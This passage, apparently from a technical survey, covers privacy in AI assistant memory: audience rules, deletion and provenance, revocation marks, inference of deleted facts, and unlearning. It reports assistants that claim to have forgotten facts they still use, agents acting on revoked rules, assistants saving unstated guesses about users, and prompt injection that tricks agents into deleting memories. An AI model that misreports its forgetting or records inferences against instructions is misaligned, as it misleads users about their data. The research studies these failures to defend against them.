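Ana told her assistant about her epilepsy in private, so the memory's audience is Ana alone. The diagnosis stays out of an email thread that includes the school, but it would also stay out of messages to the clinic. To permit sharing like this, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) adds grants, which let the owner open one memory to one additional audience. Ana could grant the clinic access to her diagnosis and later revoke it, and the revocation would take effect the next time the software called the model.

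The later paper also covers derived memory. Suppose the assistant combines a fact that Ana's head teacher knows with one that only Ana knows. The software can store them as two separate lines, each with its own audience. If the facts can't be separated, only people in both audiences may see the result, so the head teacher loses access to the harmless part as well. The software withholds any summary whose origin it can't establish. Grants don't carry over to derived records, so a derived record can't remain available after the permission it came from ends.

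The rule sometimes blocks too much. If Ana tells her brother and her sister separately about a hospital stay, the assistant can't mention it when all three are in one chat, even though they all know. Liu accepts this because letting the software guess who knows what would reintroduce the risk of leaks.

A larger gap is that the rule checks who is present rather than what a memory is used for. When Ana asks for help with her application, the rule admits all of her memories because she is alone with the assistant. The model can then write her diagnosis into the letter, and Liu's guarantee doesn't cover actions such as sending that letter. An operator could narrow the gap by treating the intended recipient as present while the assistant drafts. Even then, if Ana applied for a job at her own clinic, the grant for medical bookings would let the diagnosis into the application.

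### Limiting what remains after a task

To answer "Do I have a meeting reminder?", an agent may have to read a message that contains a name, a place and a phone number. The answer is only yes or no, but those details can end up in the agent's notes. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what an agent may read as evidence from what it may keep.

Their system works in four steps:

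1. A small language model reads the user's request, but none of the data, and proposes what the result should consist of.
2. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a fixed plan that lists the values the agent may extract, the ways it may combine them and the outputs it may release. It rejects plans that ask for something as broad as "the message text".
3. The software extracts each value and checks its type. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, it leaves the result blank.
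4. It builds the saved record only from the outputs in the plan, so the original text and any intermediate notes don't carry over.

If Ana asks when her next neurology appointment is, the assistant could read the clinic's whole letter and keep only the date. Most of the protection comes from rebuilding the record instead of cleaning it. When Chen and colleagues removed the final rebuilding step, the share of cases without unauthorized content fell from 99.6% to 34.9%.

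They prove that two messages that give the same values for everything in the plan must leave the same facts in the saved record. The proof assumes that the plan is right and that the software extracts the values correctly. On a more complicated set of 300 requests, plans based on the small model's proposals captured the intended meaning 194 times, and those based on a much larger model's proposals did so 288 times. The mistakes didn't expose private information in that test, but they would leave Ana with a wrong or missing answer.

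The plan also comes from the current request, not from Ana's earlier permission. If she says "fill in every box on this form" and one box is for health information, a plan that follows her request could authorize the disclosure. Purpose IR is most useful for stopping the assistant from storing things it only needed to read.

| Design | Private information exposed | Without the design | Effect on usefulness |
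|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Mem | 0.33% of replies to requests that needed only preferences | 16% with the full history in context | On tasks where it could use the information, won or tied 45–71% of comparisons with the full history |
| Audience-bound memory | None of 200,000 contexts | 82% of contexts | Found 97% of the permitted evidence it needed, against 67% without the rule |
| Purpose IR | 0.4% of 1,200 cases | 75% of cases | Completed 83% of tasks, against 81% without it |

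The rows measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. SP-Mem's figures concern replies, the audience figures concern what the model read, and Purpose IR's concern what remained afterward. All three tests used invented data. The 82% comes from conversations built to contain tempting facts about other people, and the zero follows from the rule, provided the software identifies everyone correctly. More surprisingly, the audience rule improved retrieval, because forbidden memories no longer took up places among the five items the software fetched.

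### What Ana would notice

If the model ignores an instruction, Ana can at least recognize what went wrong. She may find "my epilepsy is well controlled" in the draft of her letter and delete it, though if the agent submits the form itself, she might not learn of the disclosure until an interviewer mentions it.

Filter errors are harder to spot. A filter depends on somebody or something labeling each entry correctly. The entry "takes lamotrigine every evening" names an epilepsy drug, but software may file it under daily routine and let it through. The opposite error could hide the fact that Ana trained her colleagues in first aid for seizures, because the entry looks medical. Her application would then omit one of her best qualifications. She would see a slightly weak letter and have no reason to suspect her privacy settings. With the audience rule, one unfamiliar address in an email thread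 could make the assistant seem to forget everything about her.

When a purpose is ambiguous, the assistant may apply it inconsistently. It might mention flickering lights on one school's form and leave the same box empty on another's. If Ana complains, it may become too cautious and stop reminding her to take her tablets on a trip.

A memory can also shape an answer without appearing in it. Suppose Ana asks which schools she should apply to, and the assistant leaves out one that runs overnight trips. The list contains no health information, so a program checking it would find nothing wrong, and Ana wouldn't know that the school had been a candidate. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, showed that such traces can be measured. They trained a classifier to guess from Claude Opus 4.6's routine messages whether particular facts were in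 its memory, and the classifier did much better than a model that looked for the facts in the text.

Telling a model how to treat a memory does little to prevent this kind of influence. In one of Liu and Ding's tests, the assistant had a stored claim that contradicted the evidence it was given. The claim misled the assistant in 91.7% of cases when the software inserted memories unchanged, and in 82% to 85% with the filters and labels, which often let the claim through. The assistant was never misled this way when there were no memories in the context.

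## Deleting a memory and the records derived from it

The surest way to stop a memory from influencing an answer is to remove it from storage. Suppose Ana withdraws her consent by typing "Please forget that I have epilepsy." The model may well reply that it has forgotten, but the record stays in storage unless software outside the model deletes it.

### Telling the assistant to forget

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) tested how well requests to forget work. Each of 100 invented users told a model ten facts about themselves and later asked it to remove one. The model's context contained the whole conversation and an instruction to remove information on request. OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano still answered 98.5% of the questions about facts that users had asked it to forget, and gpt-4.1-nano answered 96%.

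In another test, with longer facts about fictitious authors, gpt-5-nano's accuracy on the "forgotten" facts rose from 89% to 95% after the requests to forget them. Each request may have raised accuracy by repeating the fact closer to the question. Ana's request also repeats her diagnosis.

In August 2026 Ohrimenko also tried three products. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a fact again in the exchange right after the user told it to forget that fact. Microsoft 365 Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but then referred to it because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned living in Paris but left an exchange about swimming in the Seine and a list of museums that began with the Louvre. When the user asked for a job application naming a preferred city, Gemini chose Paris. The test took place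 outside France, so the user's location doesn't explain the answer. These single demonstrations show that the failures happen, but not how often.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memory systems forget information on request. The researchers generated 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, and ran them through six memory systems with up to three models. A control version of each conversation left the requests out, so that a system couldn't get credit for forgetting what it had never stored. To fulfill a request, a system had to withhold the information even when asked trick questions, keep unrelated facts, and still be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. No system fulfilled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). When the only test was a direct question, success rates were still only between 7% and 41%.

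Most of the requests to forget never changed the stored records. One system saved the request as another message. Another condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LangMem, paired with GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a street address. Requests to forget a whole category, such as everything medical, were among the hardest. The open-source memory layer mem0, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, failed at every request to forget a single fact, which is what Ana wants.

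### Recording which messages a reply came from

An operator can delete derived records only if it can tell which ones they are. For that it needs provenance, a record of the sources behind each stored item. Ohrimenko's remedy, DeLLM, is software that sits between the user and the model and records provenance as the conversation goes along. It handles each new message in three steps:

1. It searches the stored messages and picks up to five that resemble the new one.
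2. It gives the model only those messages and the new one, in a fresh session, so the model has nothing else about the user to draw on.
3. It saves the reply and records which messages were in the context when the model wrote it.

These records form a provenance graph, in which an arrow from message 1 to message 4 means that the model read message 1 when it wrote message 4. To carry out a deletion, the software finds the messages that match the user's request and follows every arrow leading away from them. It continues from each message it reaches until there are no arrows left, then deletes them all. In symbols, the set of messages to delete along with message m is

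Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ Dep(m′)

where m′ stands for every reply that had m in its context. Because the definition refers to itself, it also covers replies based on other replies.

The paper's example is an eight-message conversation in which the user writes the odd-numbered messages and the model writes the even-numbered ones. In message 1, the user mentions living in Paris.

| Reply | Messages in its context | If the user deletes message 1 |
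|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Deleted |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | Deleted |
| 6 | 5 | Kept |
| 8 | 1 and 7 | Deleted |

Deleting message 1 therefore also removes 2, 4 and 8. A search for "I live in Paris" finds only messages 1 and 2, but anyone reading 4 and 8 could still work out the city. Message 6 stays because it was generated without message 1, which DeLLM had left out of the context as irrelevant to the question in message 5. If the model had received the whole conversation every time, message 6 would have to be deleted too, even if it had nothing to do with Paris.

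In the test with invented users, DeLLM reduced the share of questions answered about deleted facts to 2.5% with both models, close to the 1% to 1.7% that models with no memory got right by guessing. Accuracy on the facts users wanted to keep stayed at 100%. On a set of ordinary conversations between two people, DeLLM was less accurate than the full history. gpt-4.1-nano answered 79% of questions correctly with DeLLM and 84% with the full history, presumably because the few messages DeLLM picked sometimes didn't contain the answer. On the longer facts about authors, DeLLM did better than the full history, at 89% against 68%.

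A simpler method, which doesn't track provenance, is to delete every message whose embedding is similar enough to the request. Ohrimenko compared the two methods on 20 of the invented users. With a similarity threshold of 0.2, the model could still answer 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its accuracy on retained facts fell from 100% to 86%. To delete as thoroughly as DeLLM, the threshold had to drop to 0.1, which removed so many unrelated messages that accuracy on retained facts fell to 25.8%. The right threshold also varies between sets of conversations, so an operator couldn't choose one that suits every user.

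DeLLM has its own gap because no arrows lead to the user's messages. If someone deletes "I live in Paris" but has also written "I usually run next to the Seine", the second message stays unless the search happens to match it. *MemCut* (2026) studies facts that an agent can piece together again, so it treats deleting a disclosure and everything derived from it as only a baseline.

### Why one deletion can remove so much

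Most assistants always include the last few messages in the context, but DeLLM deliberately does not. Suppose Ana mentions her epilepsy in message 1, and the assistant's software always includes the previous exchange. Reply 2 depends on message 1, reply 4 depends on reply 2, and so on. Message 1 soon drops out of the context, but later replies still depend on it because each may include something from the one before. Deleting message 1 therefore removes every later reply, including the recipe she asked for an hour afterward.

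Summaries cause the same problem on a larger scale. A profile drawn from 50 chats depends on all 50. If the software adds the profile to every context, each later reply also depends on those chats, and deleting a single message from one of them could remove months of conversation.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how far deletion spreads. Their system, LinEra, encrypts each stored item with a key computed partly from the keys of everything the model read when it wrote the item. If the operator destroys the key to Ana's message, nobody can compute the keys to anything derived from it. Those records, including copies in old backups, become unreadable without anyone having to find them.

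The researchers planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memory. The model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into summaries or saved facts. When they erased only the original messages, an attacker with access to the files could still recover 67 of the secrets at least in part, compared with none when they used LinEra.

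The price is the loss of other memories. A memory that depends on f messages survives, when the operator deletes a random share p of all messages, with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, and a memory is erased when any message it is based on is deleted, a memory based on four messages survives 96% of the time and one based on 100 messages survives 37% of the time. In the experiment, the model first wrote memories once per session, with earlier summaries in its context. Each memory depended on an average of about 180 messages, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the memories. When the model instead wrote memories from four messages at a time, without seeing earlier summaries, the same deletion erased 3.8%.

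Ana would delete one particular message rather than a random 1%. In a run with a smaller model that summarized whole sessions, deleting one message erased an average of 58 derived memories out of roughly 190 per conversation, so she could lose almost a third of what the assistant had written about her.

Writing from a few messages at a time led to better answers, but it also made the model even more likely to copy secrets exactly, which it did 68 times out of 71. An operator that adopted this method without tracking provenance would probably leave more of Ana's words behind after a deletion. Existing products may also need changes before they can delete strictly without losing nearly everything. The memory layer mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts, so when Ameur and colleagues added LinEra and deleted two messages out of six, only one of the 11 memories survived.

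### Rebuilding a summary

Much of this loss is reversible. If the operator knows which three chats produced the profile line about Ana's job, epilepsy and morning appointments, it can delete the line and have a model write a new one from the two chats that don't mention epilepsy. Ohrimenko suggests handling summaries in DeLLM this way. When Ameur and colleagues tested the idea, deleting 1% of the messages lowered the assistant's score for overlap with the correct answers from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. The score returned to 27.9 after a model rewrote the memories of 169 affected sessions, which took 19 minutes on one graphics processor.

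*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes everything derived from the deleted source out of service before repairing anything. Otherwise the agent might act on an outdated summary in the meantime, or use it as a source for the new one. The software then rebuilds items from the remaining sources, and if one summary draws on another, it rebuilds the underlying summary first. An item returns to service only after passing a check. *Stashbird* (2026) likewise keeps outdated summaries out of search results until it has regenerated them.

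After deletions, however, MemoRepair could restore only 22.4% of the items it considered for repair on the ToolBench benchmark and 5.1% on MemoryArena. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. The items differed from those in the LinEra results, which look much better. A session summary has many other sources, whereas a saved answer or a stored tool result often depends entirely on the record the user deleted. Ana's profile line is easy to rebuild, but her assistant's rule against overnight flights is hard to rebuild and shouldn't be rebuilt, because its only basis was her epilepsy.

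Both results assume complete provenance, as does *AfterDeleteBench*, which describes its version of this repair as an idealized upper bound. Existing products do much less. In tests of six memory systems by Zhao and colleagues, 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items stayed available after a source changed or disappeared. According to *Deleting Data from the Graph*, in the documentation for Zep, a memory service for developers, deleting an episode (such as a message) removes the facts that came only from that episode. It doesn't rewrite summaries that also draw on other episodes, so the deleted information may remain there.

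Facts that the episode had overridden also stay marked as invalid after the deletion. If Ana's message had overridden an entry such as "has no health conditions", that mark would be a fairly strong hint that she has one.

### What different deletions leave behind

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of deleting the same information. They hid random codes in chat histories, had a model condense the chats into key facts, deleted the codes in one of the five ways and then tried to get the agent to reveal them. The table shows the share of codes that the agent still revealed when it ran on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

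| Deletion mode | What happens to the original | What happens to the summary | Codes still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for comparison | Stays | Stays | 21% |
| Original only | The software removes the code but keeps the old embedding | Stays | 21% |
| Original and new summary | The software removes the code and recomputes the embedding | A model rewrites it from the cleaned text | 0% |
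| Full purge | The software removes the code, recomputes the embedding and drops empty entries | Same as the original | 0% |
| Redaction | A visible marker replaces the code | Same as the original | 0% |

Only about a fifth of the codes had reached the summaries, but deleting the originals removed none of those. GPT-4o-mini gave almost the same result. With that model, 22% of the codes remained after the software deleted only the originals, and none remained when it also rewrote the summary, purged it or blacked out the code.

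The zeros offer Ana limited reassurance, because the deletion test used only 50 chat histories and a random code is unusually easy to delete. The code appears in a text exactly or not at all, whereas Ana's diagnosis could survive in other words, such as the name of her medication. The redaction mode was meant to test whether a model would fill the gap from the surrounding text, but no model could guess a random code. A model could probably make a good guess at the missing word in "sees a neurologist for her [REDACTED]". For facts like Ana's, rewriting the summary from clean sources therefore seems much safer than redacting it.

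### Marking a record instead of deleting it

An operator can also keep a record but mark it as no longer valid, which is called soft revocation. Some memory systems do this so they can still answer questions about the past, such as where someone lived last year. The mark helps a person who has withdrawn consent only if the software checks it before giving records to the model.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this in five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers gave each system an old rule and the newer rule that replaced it. In one scenario, the old rule allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release and the new rule forbade it. An agent then received an ordinary request, searched the memory and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old rule allowed. The researchers ran each of nine models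 ten times on each of nine scenarios. In some runs, they stored the old rule with the mark already on it. In others, they supplied plain text about the change and left the system to work out that the old rule had ended.

No system enforced the revocation in every case, and they failed in three ways:

- *No mark.* When they learned of the change from plain text, cognee, langmem and mem0 stored both rules without recording that one had ended.
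- *A hidden mark.* Zep marked some of the old rules but didn't show the mark to the application, which therefore couldn't filter them out.
- *An unused mark.* Graphiti returned the old rule even though it was visibly marked. So did mem0 after the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default.

When the mark was available but the search didn't use it, the old rule always came first in the results, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They never took it when the search excluded marked records. Telling the model to disregard outdated rules lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because the text it received didn't show which rule was outdated.

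Shen and colleagues also built a guard that checks search results before the agent reads them. It removes any record with a visible mark, then looks for pairs of records that contradict each other and withholds the older one, or keeps both if it can't determine which is older. The guard was as effective as a filter in the store when the mark was visible. It was less reliable without a visible mark, catching only 4 of 14 revoked records from Zep and, in one test on mem0, withholding 6 of 24 records that were still valid.

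Filtering out a marked record can also leave behind the records derived from it. In a further test on Graphiti, agents that had followed an old rule wrote down their decisions, and the researchers saved these notes as current records. When another agent later did a related task, the filter removed the old rule but not the note, and the agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of cases. The rate was only 7.5% when Graphiti's own software selected what to keep, because it discarded most of the notes.

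These experiments are about outdated company policies, so they bear on consent only by analogy. A new policy contradicts the one it replaces, but Ana's withdrawal doesn't produce a new fact about her health. The guard would have no contradiction to find, and Ana would depend entirely on the mark. The 43.1% rate also comes from tasks in which the old rule directly permitted the harmful choice, so we can't use it to predict how often an assistant would mention a revoked diagnosis. But the way a store searches its records doesn't depend on why someone revoked one, so software that ignores the mark on an old policy will presumably ignore the mark on Ana's epilepsy record too.

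### Choosing how to delete

The operator first has to decide how far a deletion should spread. Strict deletion removes everything the model wrote with Ana's message in its context, even if the message made no difference. Ohrimenko mentions milder rules, such as deleting only the replies that had the message directly in their context, or only those it strongly influenced. Ameur and colleagues tried a rule of the second kind, which treats only the three most similar items in the context as a memory's sources. With the smaller model, this rule erased 56 items, while strict deletion erased 526. With the larger one, it left the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets recoverable, though not the secrets themselves. That might be acceptable for a door code, since knowing that someone has one is harmless, but not for a diagnosis, where the topic is the secret. When the model wrote its memories from four messages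 at a time, the milder rule left no secrets or topics recoverable, so an operator with well-designed memory might be able to delete less without leaving much behind.

Unlike deletion, marking would let Ana change her mind and let the operator undo a mistake. DeLLM allows either marking or deletion, because its definition requires only that the deleted messages never reach the model again. In Europe, though, an operator that loses its only legal ground for holding health data has to erase them, so marking could serve only as a short first step. The operator could mark the records at once, have the storage software exclude them from every search, and then rebuild the summaries and delete the originals. It should also check what its delete function does, because Ameur and colleagues found that mem0's function copied the text of each deleted memory into a history file.

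Deletion can also be automatic or wait for the user's approval. Ohrimenko suggests showing users every message that the software intends to remove, with the reason for each. This would help when a request is ambiguous, or when hidden instructions in an email or web page trick an agent into trying to delete memories (prompt injection). But a strict deletion could put dozens of items on Ana's list, and she would probably approve them all without reading. It might be enough to ask her about the messages that match her request and any derived records that the software can't rebuild. The assistant should not use any of them while it waits for her answer, so that her diagnosis doesn't stay in use if she never replies.

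## Preventing the agent from inferring a deleted fact again

Suppose the operator has deleted Ana's message about her epilepsy and everything the assistant derived from it. Three other records remain. The clinic's software put a neurology appointment in her calendar, she set a monthly reminder to collect her prescription, and she once mentioned that she can't drive until March. None of these came from the deleted message, so tracing provenance doesn't find them. But a person or a language model that reads all three can make a good guess at the diagnosis.

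### What the other records still reveal

*MemCut*, a benchmark from October 2026, measures how often a deleted fact survives in this way. It contains 15 long invented conversations, each covering one to three months of someone's work, family and social life, with 456 secrets hidden across them. One message states each secret, and about eight others hint at it, but no single hint reveals it. In one case, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages still mention the contract, the firm's owner and the owner's husband.

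The researchers tested five memory designs with four models and measured recovery in two ways. In both, a model had to pick the secret from four options or decline to answer. To measure native recovery, they gave the model whatever the system's own search found, which shows what the assistant itself would still reveal. To measure residual recovery, they skipped the search and gave the model every surviving record that traced back to the secret or its hints. This shows what someone could work out with a better search or a stolen copy of the memory store.

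| What the software deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48–96% | 94–100% |
| The message stating the secret | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| That message and the ten search results closest to the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| That message and ten more that a model chose from 20 search results | 4–33% | 39–76% |

The gap between the columns could easily mislead Ana. In the simplest design, which stores and searches single messages, the assistant could answer questions about only 8% to 11% of the secrets after the guided deletions, but the surviving records still revealed 41% to 46% of them. Ana might ask whether she has any medical conditions, hear that the assistant doesn't know of any, and wrongly conclude that the information is gone.

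Ten extra deletions should have been enough, since no secret required more than five, but the search missed many of the hints. On average, its 20 results contained only about half of them, and in a test on 144 of the secrets, deleting all 20 still left between 43% and 72% recoverable. Letting the model choose its ten from 60 results helped more, lowering residual recovery by 12 to 24 percentage points. A search based on Ana's request would have the same weakness and would probably rank a message about a charity run for epilepsy research above "can't drive until March". Guided deletion also removed messages that weren't hints. These made up about 64% of the extra deletions in the three designs where the researchers counted them.

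The researchers designed these secrets to leave clues, so the percentages don't show how often a real deleted fact is recoverable. The model was also given the right question, which made the task easier than noticing a secret unprompted. A passing remark about a film might leave no clues, while a chronic illness probably leaves many because it brings years of appointments, prescriptions and restrictions.

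### Breaking every combination

A sufficient set is a combination of records from which someone can infer the fact, with no record to spare. To prevent the inference, the operator must delete at least one record from every sufficient set. If D is the set of records that state the fact and X is the set that the operator deletes, the deletion succeeds only if

D ⊆ X and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

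Suppose the operator has already deleted D, and four records remain in Ana's memory:

- *a:* a neurology appointment in May
- *b:* a reminder to collect lamotrigine, which treats both epilepsy and bipolar disorder
- *c:* a note that she can't drive until March
- *d:* a diary with the dates of her "episodes"

Suppose also that the sufficient sets are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, d}.

| Operator deletes | What remains | Can the agent still infer epilepsy? |
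|---|---|---|
| a | b, c, d | Yes, from b and c |
| b | a, c, d | Yes, from a and d |
| c | a, b, d | Yes, from a and b, or from a and d |
| d | a, b, c | Yes, from a and b, or from b and c |
| a and b | c, d | No |
| a and c | b, d | No |
| b and d | a, c | No |

No single deletion works, but deleting a and b does, as do two other pairs. Ana would probably prefer to delete b and d, because she could then keep the appointment and the driving note. Deleting a and c would be a poor choice because it would leave lamotrigine and "episodes", from which an assistant might conclude that she has bipolar disorder.

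An agent can still infer a deleted fact if even one set of messages sufficient to reveal it remains intact, so breaking nearly all of these sets may not be enough. In two of the designs in *MemCut*, deleting ten of 60 messages broke more than 90% of the sufficient sets on average, but 31% to 40% of the secrets remained recoverable. The same rule applies to facts in a model's weights, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the deletion that harms the model least.

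### How much inference to prevent

Making the diagnosis impossible to infer may be more than Ana can reasonably ask. Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies*, propose a milder standard for databases. After an erasure, the remaining data must reveal no more about the deleted value than the database did just before that value was stored. In their example, everyone in Irvine has one of two area codes. If a database recorded Alice's area code first and her city later, deleting the area code means deleting the city too, because the city narrows the possibilities to two. The city can stay if it was recorded before the area code.

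Under this standard, the agent could keep Ana's driving note if it dated from before she disclosed her epilepsy, but might have to delete a pharmacy reminder from the week after. The counterfactual standard is more lenient, since it lets the agent keep the reminder if Ana would have set it without disclosing her diagnosis. That seems more sensible, because it's odd for the decision to depend on the order in which she mentioned things. The choice of standard also affects how bad the benchmark results look. Most of the hints in *MemCut* came before the message that stated the secret, so an operator following the database standard would often have much less to delete.

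In tests on five data sets, Chakraborty and colleagues' method needed few extra deletions on average. But it starts from a list of rules that connect one piece of data to another. A company can write such rules for its payroll, but no one has written them for the facts of Ana's life.

Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* that extra deletions can themselves reveal the fact. If Ana shares her calendar with her brother, and the neurology appointment and the lamotrigine reminder vanish on the same day, he may wonder what they had in common. They also warn that new data can make it possible to infer a deleted value again, so the operator would have to keep checking for as long as Ana used the assistant.

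### Clues in ordinary messages

The remaining records also influence what the assistant writes to other people. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the memories of invented users, each with three records that pointed to something sensitive, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or a low income. The models then answered routine requests about hotels, travel and meals. A separate model read only the reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes.

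The researchers counted only tasks that didn't require the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the guesser named the attribute when the memory contained no such records. Each model wrote five replies per case, and a case counted if at least one reply revealed the attribute.

When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash never named the attribute, and Sonnet 5.5 named it in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser still inferred it in 25.2% of cases for GPT-6.1-Sol and about 16% for the other two. The clues often came from attempts to be helpful. For a user with diabetes, one agent asked a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies.

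In another test, closer to Ana's situation, the researchers removed the name of the condition from the records but left related details, such as insulin on a tax form. The guesser still identified the attribute from GPT-6.1-Sol's replies in 25.3% of cases, compared with 25.2% when the name was included. Deleting the word "epilepsy" but leaving mentions of lamotrigine might therefore do little to stop a hotel from guessing the condition.

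The guesser had instructions to look for private attributes. Most hotel clerks wouldn't look for them, but a company that builds profiles of its customers might be as thorough as the guesser.

### How guesses become records

An assistant can also put a deleted fact back into memory by guessing it in conversation. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users, each with 24 attributes from a real US Census survey record. Each user had 80 conversations with an assistant, and a model summarized every conversation. They ran the simulation both with and without letting the assistant read the earlier summaries. At intervals, a model tried to infer the user's attributes from the whole record. With all four models they tested, the records eventually revealed more when the assistant could read those summaries.

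The difference arose because the assistant carried forward something from an earlier conversation in 38% of its replies, often as an assumption, and users confirmed it or let it pass. Ana's assistant might write, "Since your seizures mean you can't drive, shall I look up trains?" If she answers "Yes, please", the next summary may record that she has seizures. The simulated assistants included unchallenged guesses of this kind in their summaries, although they were told to record only what the user had said.

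The researchers tested whether one guess leads to more by removing every mention of some randomly chosen attributes from the assistant's replies over ten conversations. The model newly inferred 58 of every 1,000 of these attributes, compared with 96 of every 1,000 that the researchers left alone.

Ana can't easily protect the deleted fact by objecting to the agent's guesses, because correcting a wrong guess reveals the right answer. Refusing to discuss the subject may not help either. In runs where a filter stopped users from stating their attributes, users with a disability refused to talk about disability more often than users without one. After a refusal, the model tended to guess that the user had a disability, which was right for some users and wrong for others.

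In tests with two of the models, a short instruction reduced what the records revealed to about the level without memory. It told the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. The replies remained just as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier conversations. Nearly all of these users were simulated, but in a pilot with eight people, all eight also revealed more with memory on, even though the researchers had asked them not to state any attributes.

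### Whether consent covers inferences

Ana agreed to a reminder about lamotrigine so that she wouldn't run out of tablets. Collecting tablets doesn't require a diagnosis, so inferring why she takes them goes beyond the reminder's purpose. One could argue that she agreed to the inference too, because anyone can look up what the drug treats, and a model that knows the name will also know its uses. But she has also withdrawn her consent to the assistant holding this fact, and her withdrawal would mean little if the assistant could infer "Has epilepsy" and save it again after the operator deleted it.

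Some American laws support her. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.373.010* defines "collecting" health data to include inferring or deriving them. The full health privacy act, *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023), covers information drawn from nonhealth data if a company uses it to link someone with a health condition. The state attorney general confirms in *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy* that this can include health conclusions drawn from purchases. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* generally require consent for sensitive inferences. They allow an exemption for people over 13 only if, among other things, the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer.

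An operator can't stop a model from associating lamotrigine with epilepsy while it reads the reminder, but it can stop the assistant from saving that conclusion or passing it on. It seems reasonable to treat Ana's consent as covering the association but not saving or sharing it.

### Deleting, forbidding or warning

The remaining records are useful, and Ana agreed to them separately. If the operator deletes the reminder to protect her privacy, she may miss a dose and have a seizure. Deletion does give the best protection against a breach, because a thief can't combine records that no longer exist. But the operator has to find the right records, and its software has to know about the epilepsy to search for clues to it.

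The operator can also keep the records and forbid the agent from inferring the fact from them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends labeling each memory as the user's statement, a retrieved document or a model's inference, with a rule against saving inferences. In its example, an assistant may remember that an officer "prefers Telugu" because the officer said so, but may not save its own guess that the officer is "probably junior". This rule would keep an obvious guess about epilepsy out of the agent's memory of Ana. But if Ana had failed to correct a guess, a summary might present it as her own statement, and the rule could then let it through. So the operator would also need the instruction that Kaneko and colleagues tested.

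A test can make a ban look more successful than it is. Xie and colleagues included in their tests requests to forget a conclusion that the user had never stated but that followed from other facts. For these requests, they checked only whether the conclusion was gone, not what happened to the facts behind it. Ana's assistant could pass such a test even if anyone with access to her calendar and reminders could still work out the diagnosis.

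After the deletion, the operator could also have a model read Ana's other records and warn her that the appointment and the reminder together still suggest why she takes the tablets. She might then change "collect lamotrigine" to "collect prescription", so that two of the three sufficient sets no longer support the inference and she loses nothing. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that an assistant explain the risk and ask for approval before it sends a revealing reply. However, the model can warn her only about the combinations it finds.

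For most people in Ana's position, forbidding the agent to save or mention the inference and warning them once in private is probably a better default than automatic deletion. The operator could then delete whatever Ana chooses and offer to remove records that have served their purpose, such as last year's neurology appointments.

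## Removing personal information from a model's weights

The records discussed so far are stored outside the model. If the operator also trained a model on Ana's chats, the weights may contain information about her epilepsy, but they have no entry that the operator could delete.

### When a memory reaches the weights

With most assistants, a memory stays in external storage and never gets that far. There are three exceptions:

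- *Training on chats.* The operator adds saved conversations to the training data for a later model, if the product and the user's settings allow it. A fact that Ana mentioned in fifty chats is likelier to stick than one she mentioned once.
- *Personal fine-tuning.* The operator trains a model further on one person's data so that it picks up that person's facts or style. The model may read the same few hundred messages several times, so it is much more likely to remember the diagnosis.
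- *Learning in use.* Some experimental models adjust part of their weights as they read, so a conversation alone can change them. Unless the operator logs everything such a model reads, it can't later repeat the learning without Ana's words.

### Why one person's data has no single location

During training, software gives the model a batch of texts and measures how badly it predicts each next word. The software then calculates which tiny change to each weight would have improved the predictions, and makes all of these changes at once. Ana's chat is in a batch with other people's texts, so the update depends on all of them. Training on the next batch starts from the changed weights, so every later update also depends slightly on her chat.

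The operator can't just subtract the update from Ana's batch, because it calculated every later update from weights that her chat had already altered. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the reasons unlearning is hard. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data usually end with different weights. Comparing a model trained on her chat with one that wasn't would therefore not isolate the chat's effect.

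Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a model that matter most for a certain kind of fact. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traced a model's answers to questions about dangerous biology mainly to ten of its layers, and edited about 3.2% of the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is still more than 250 million, and those weights probably contribute to many other answers too.

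### Exact unlearning

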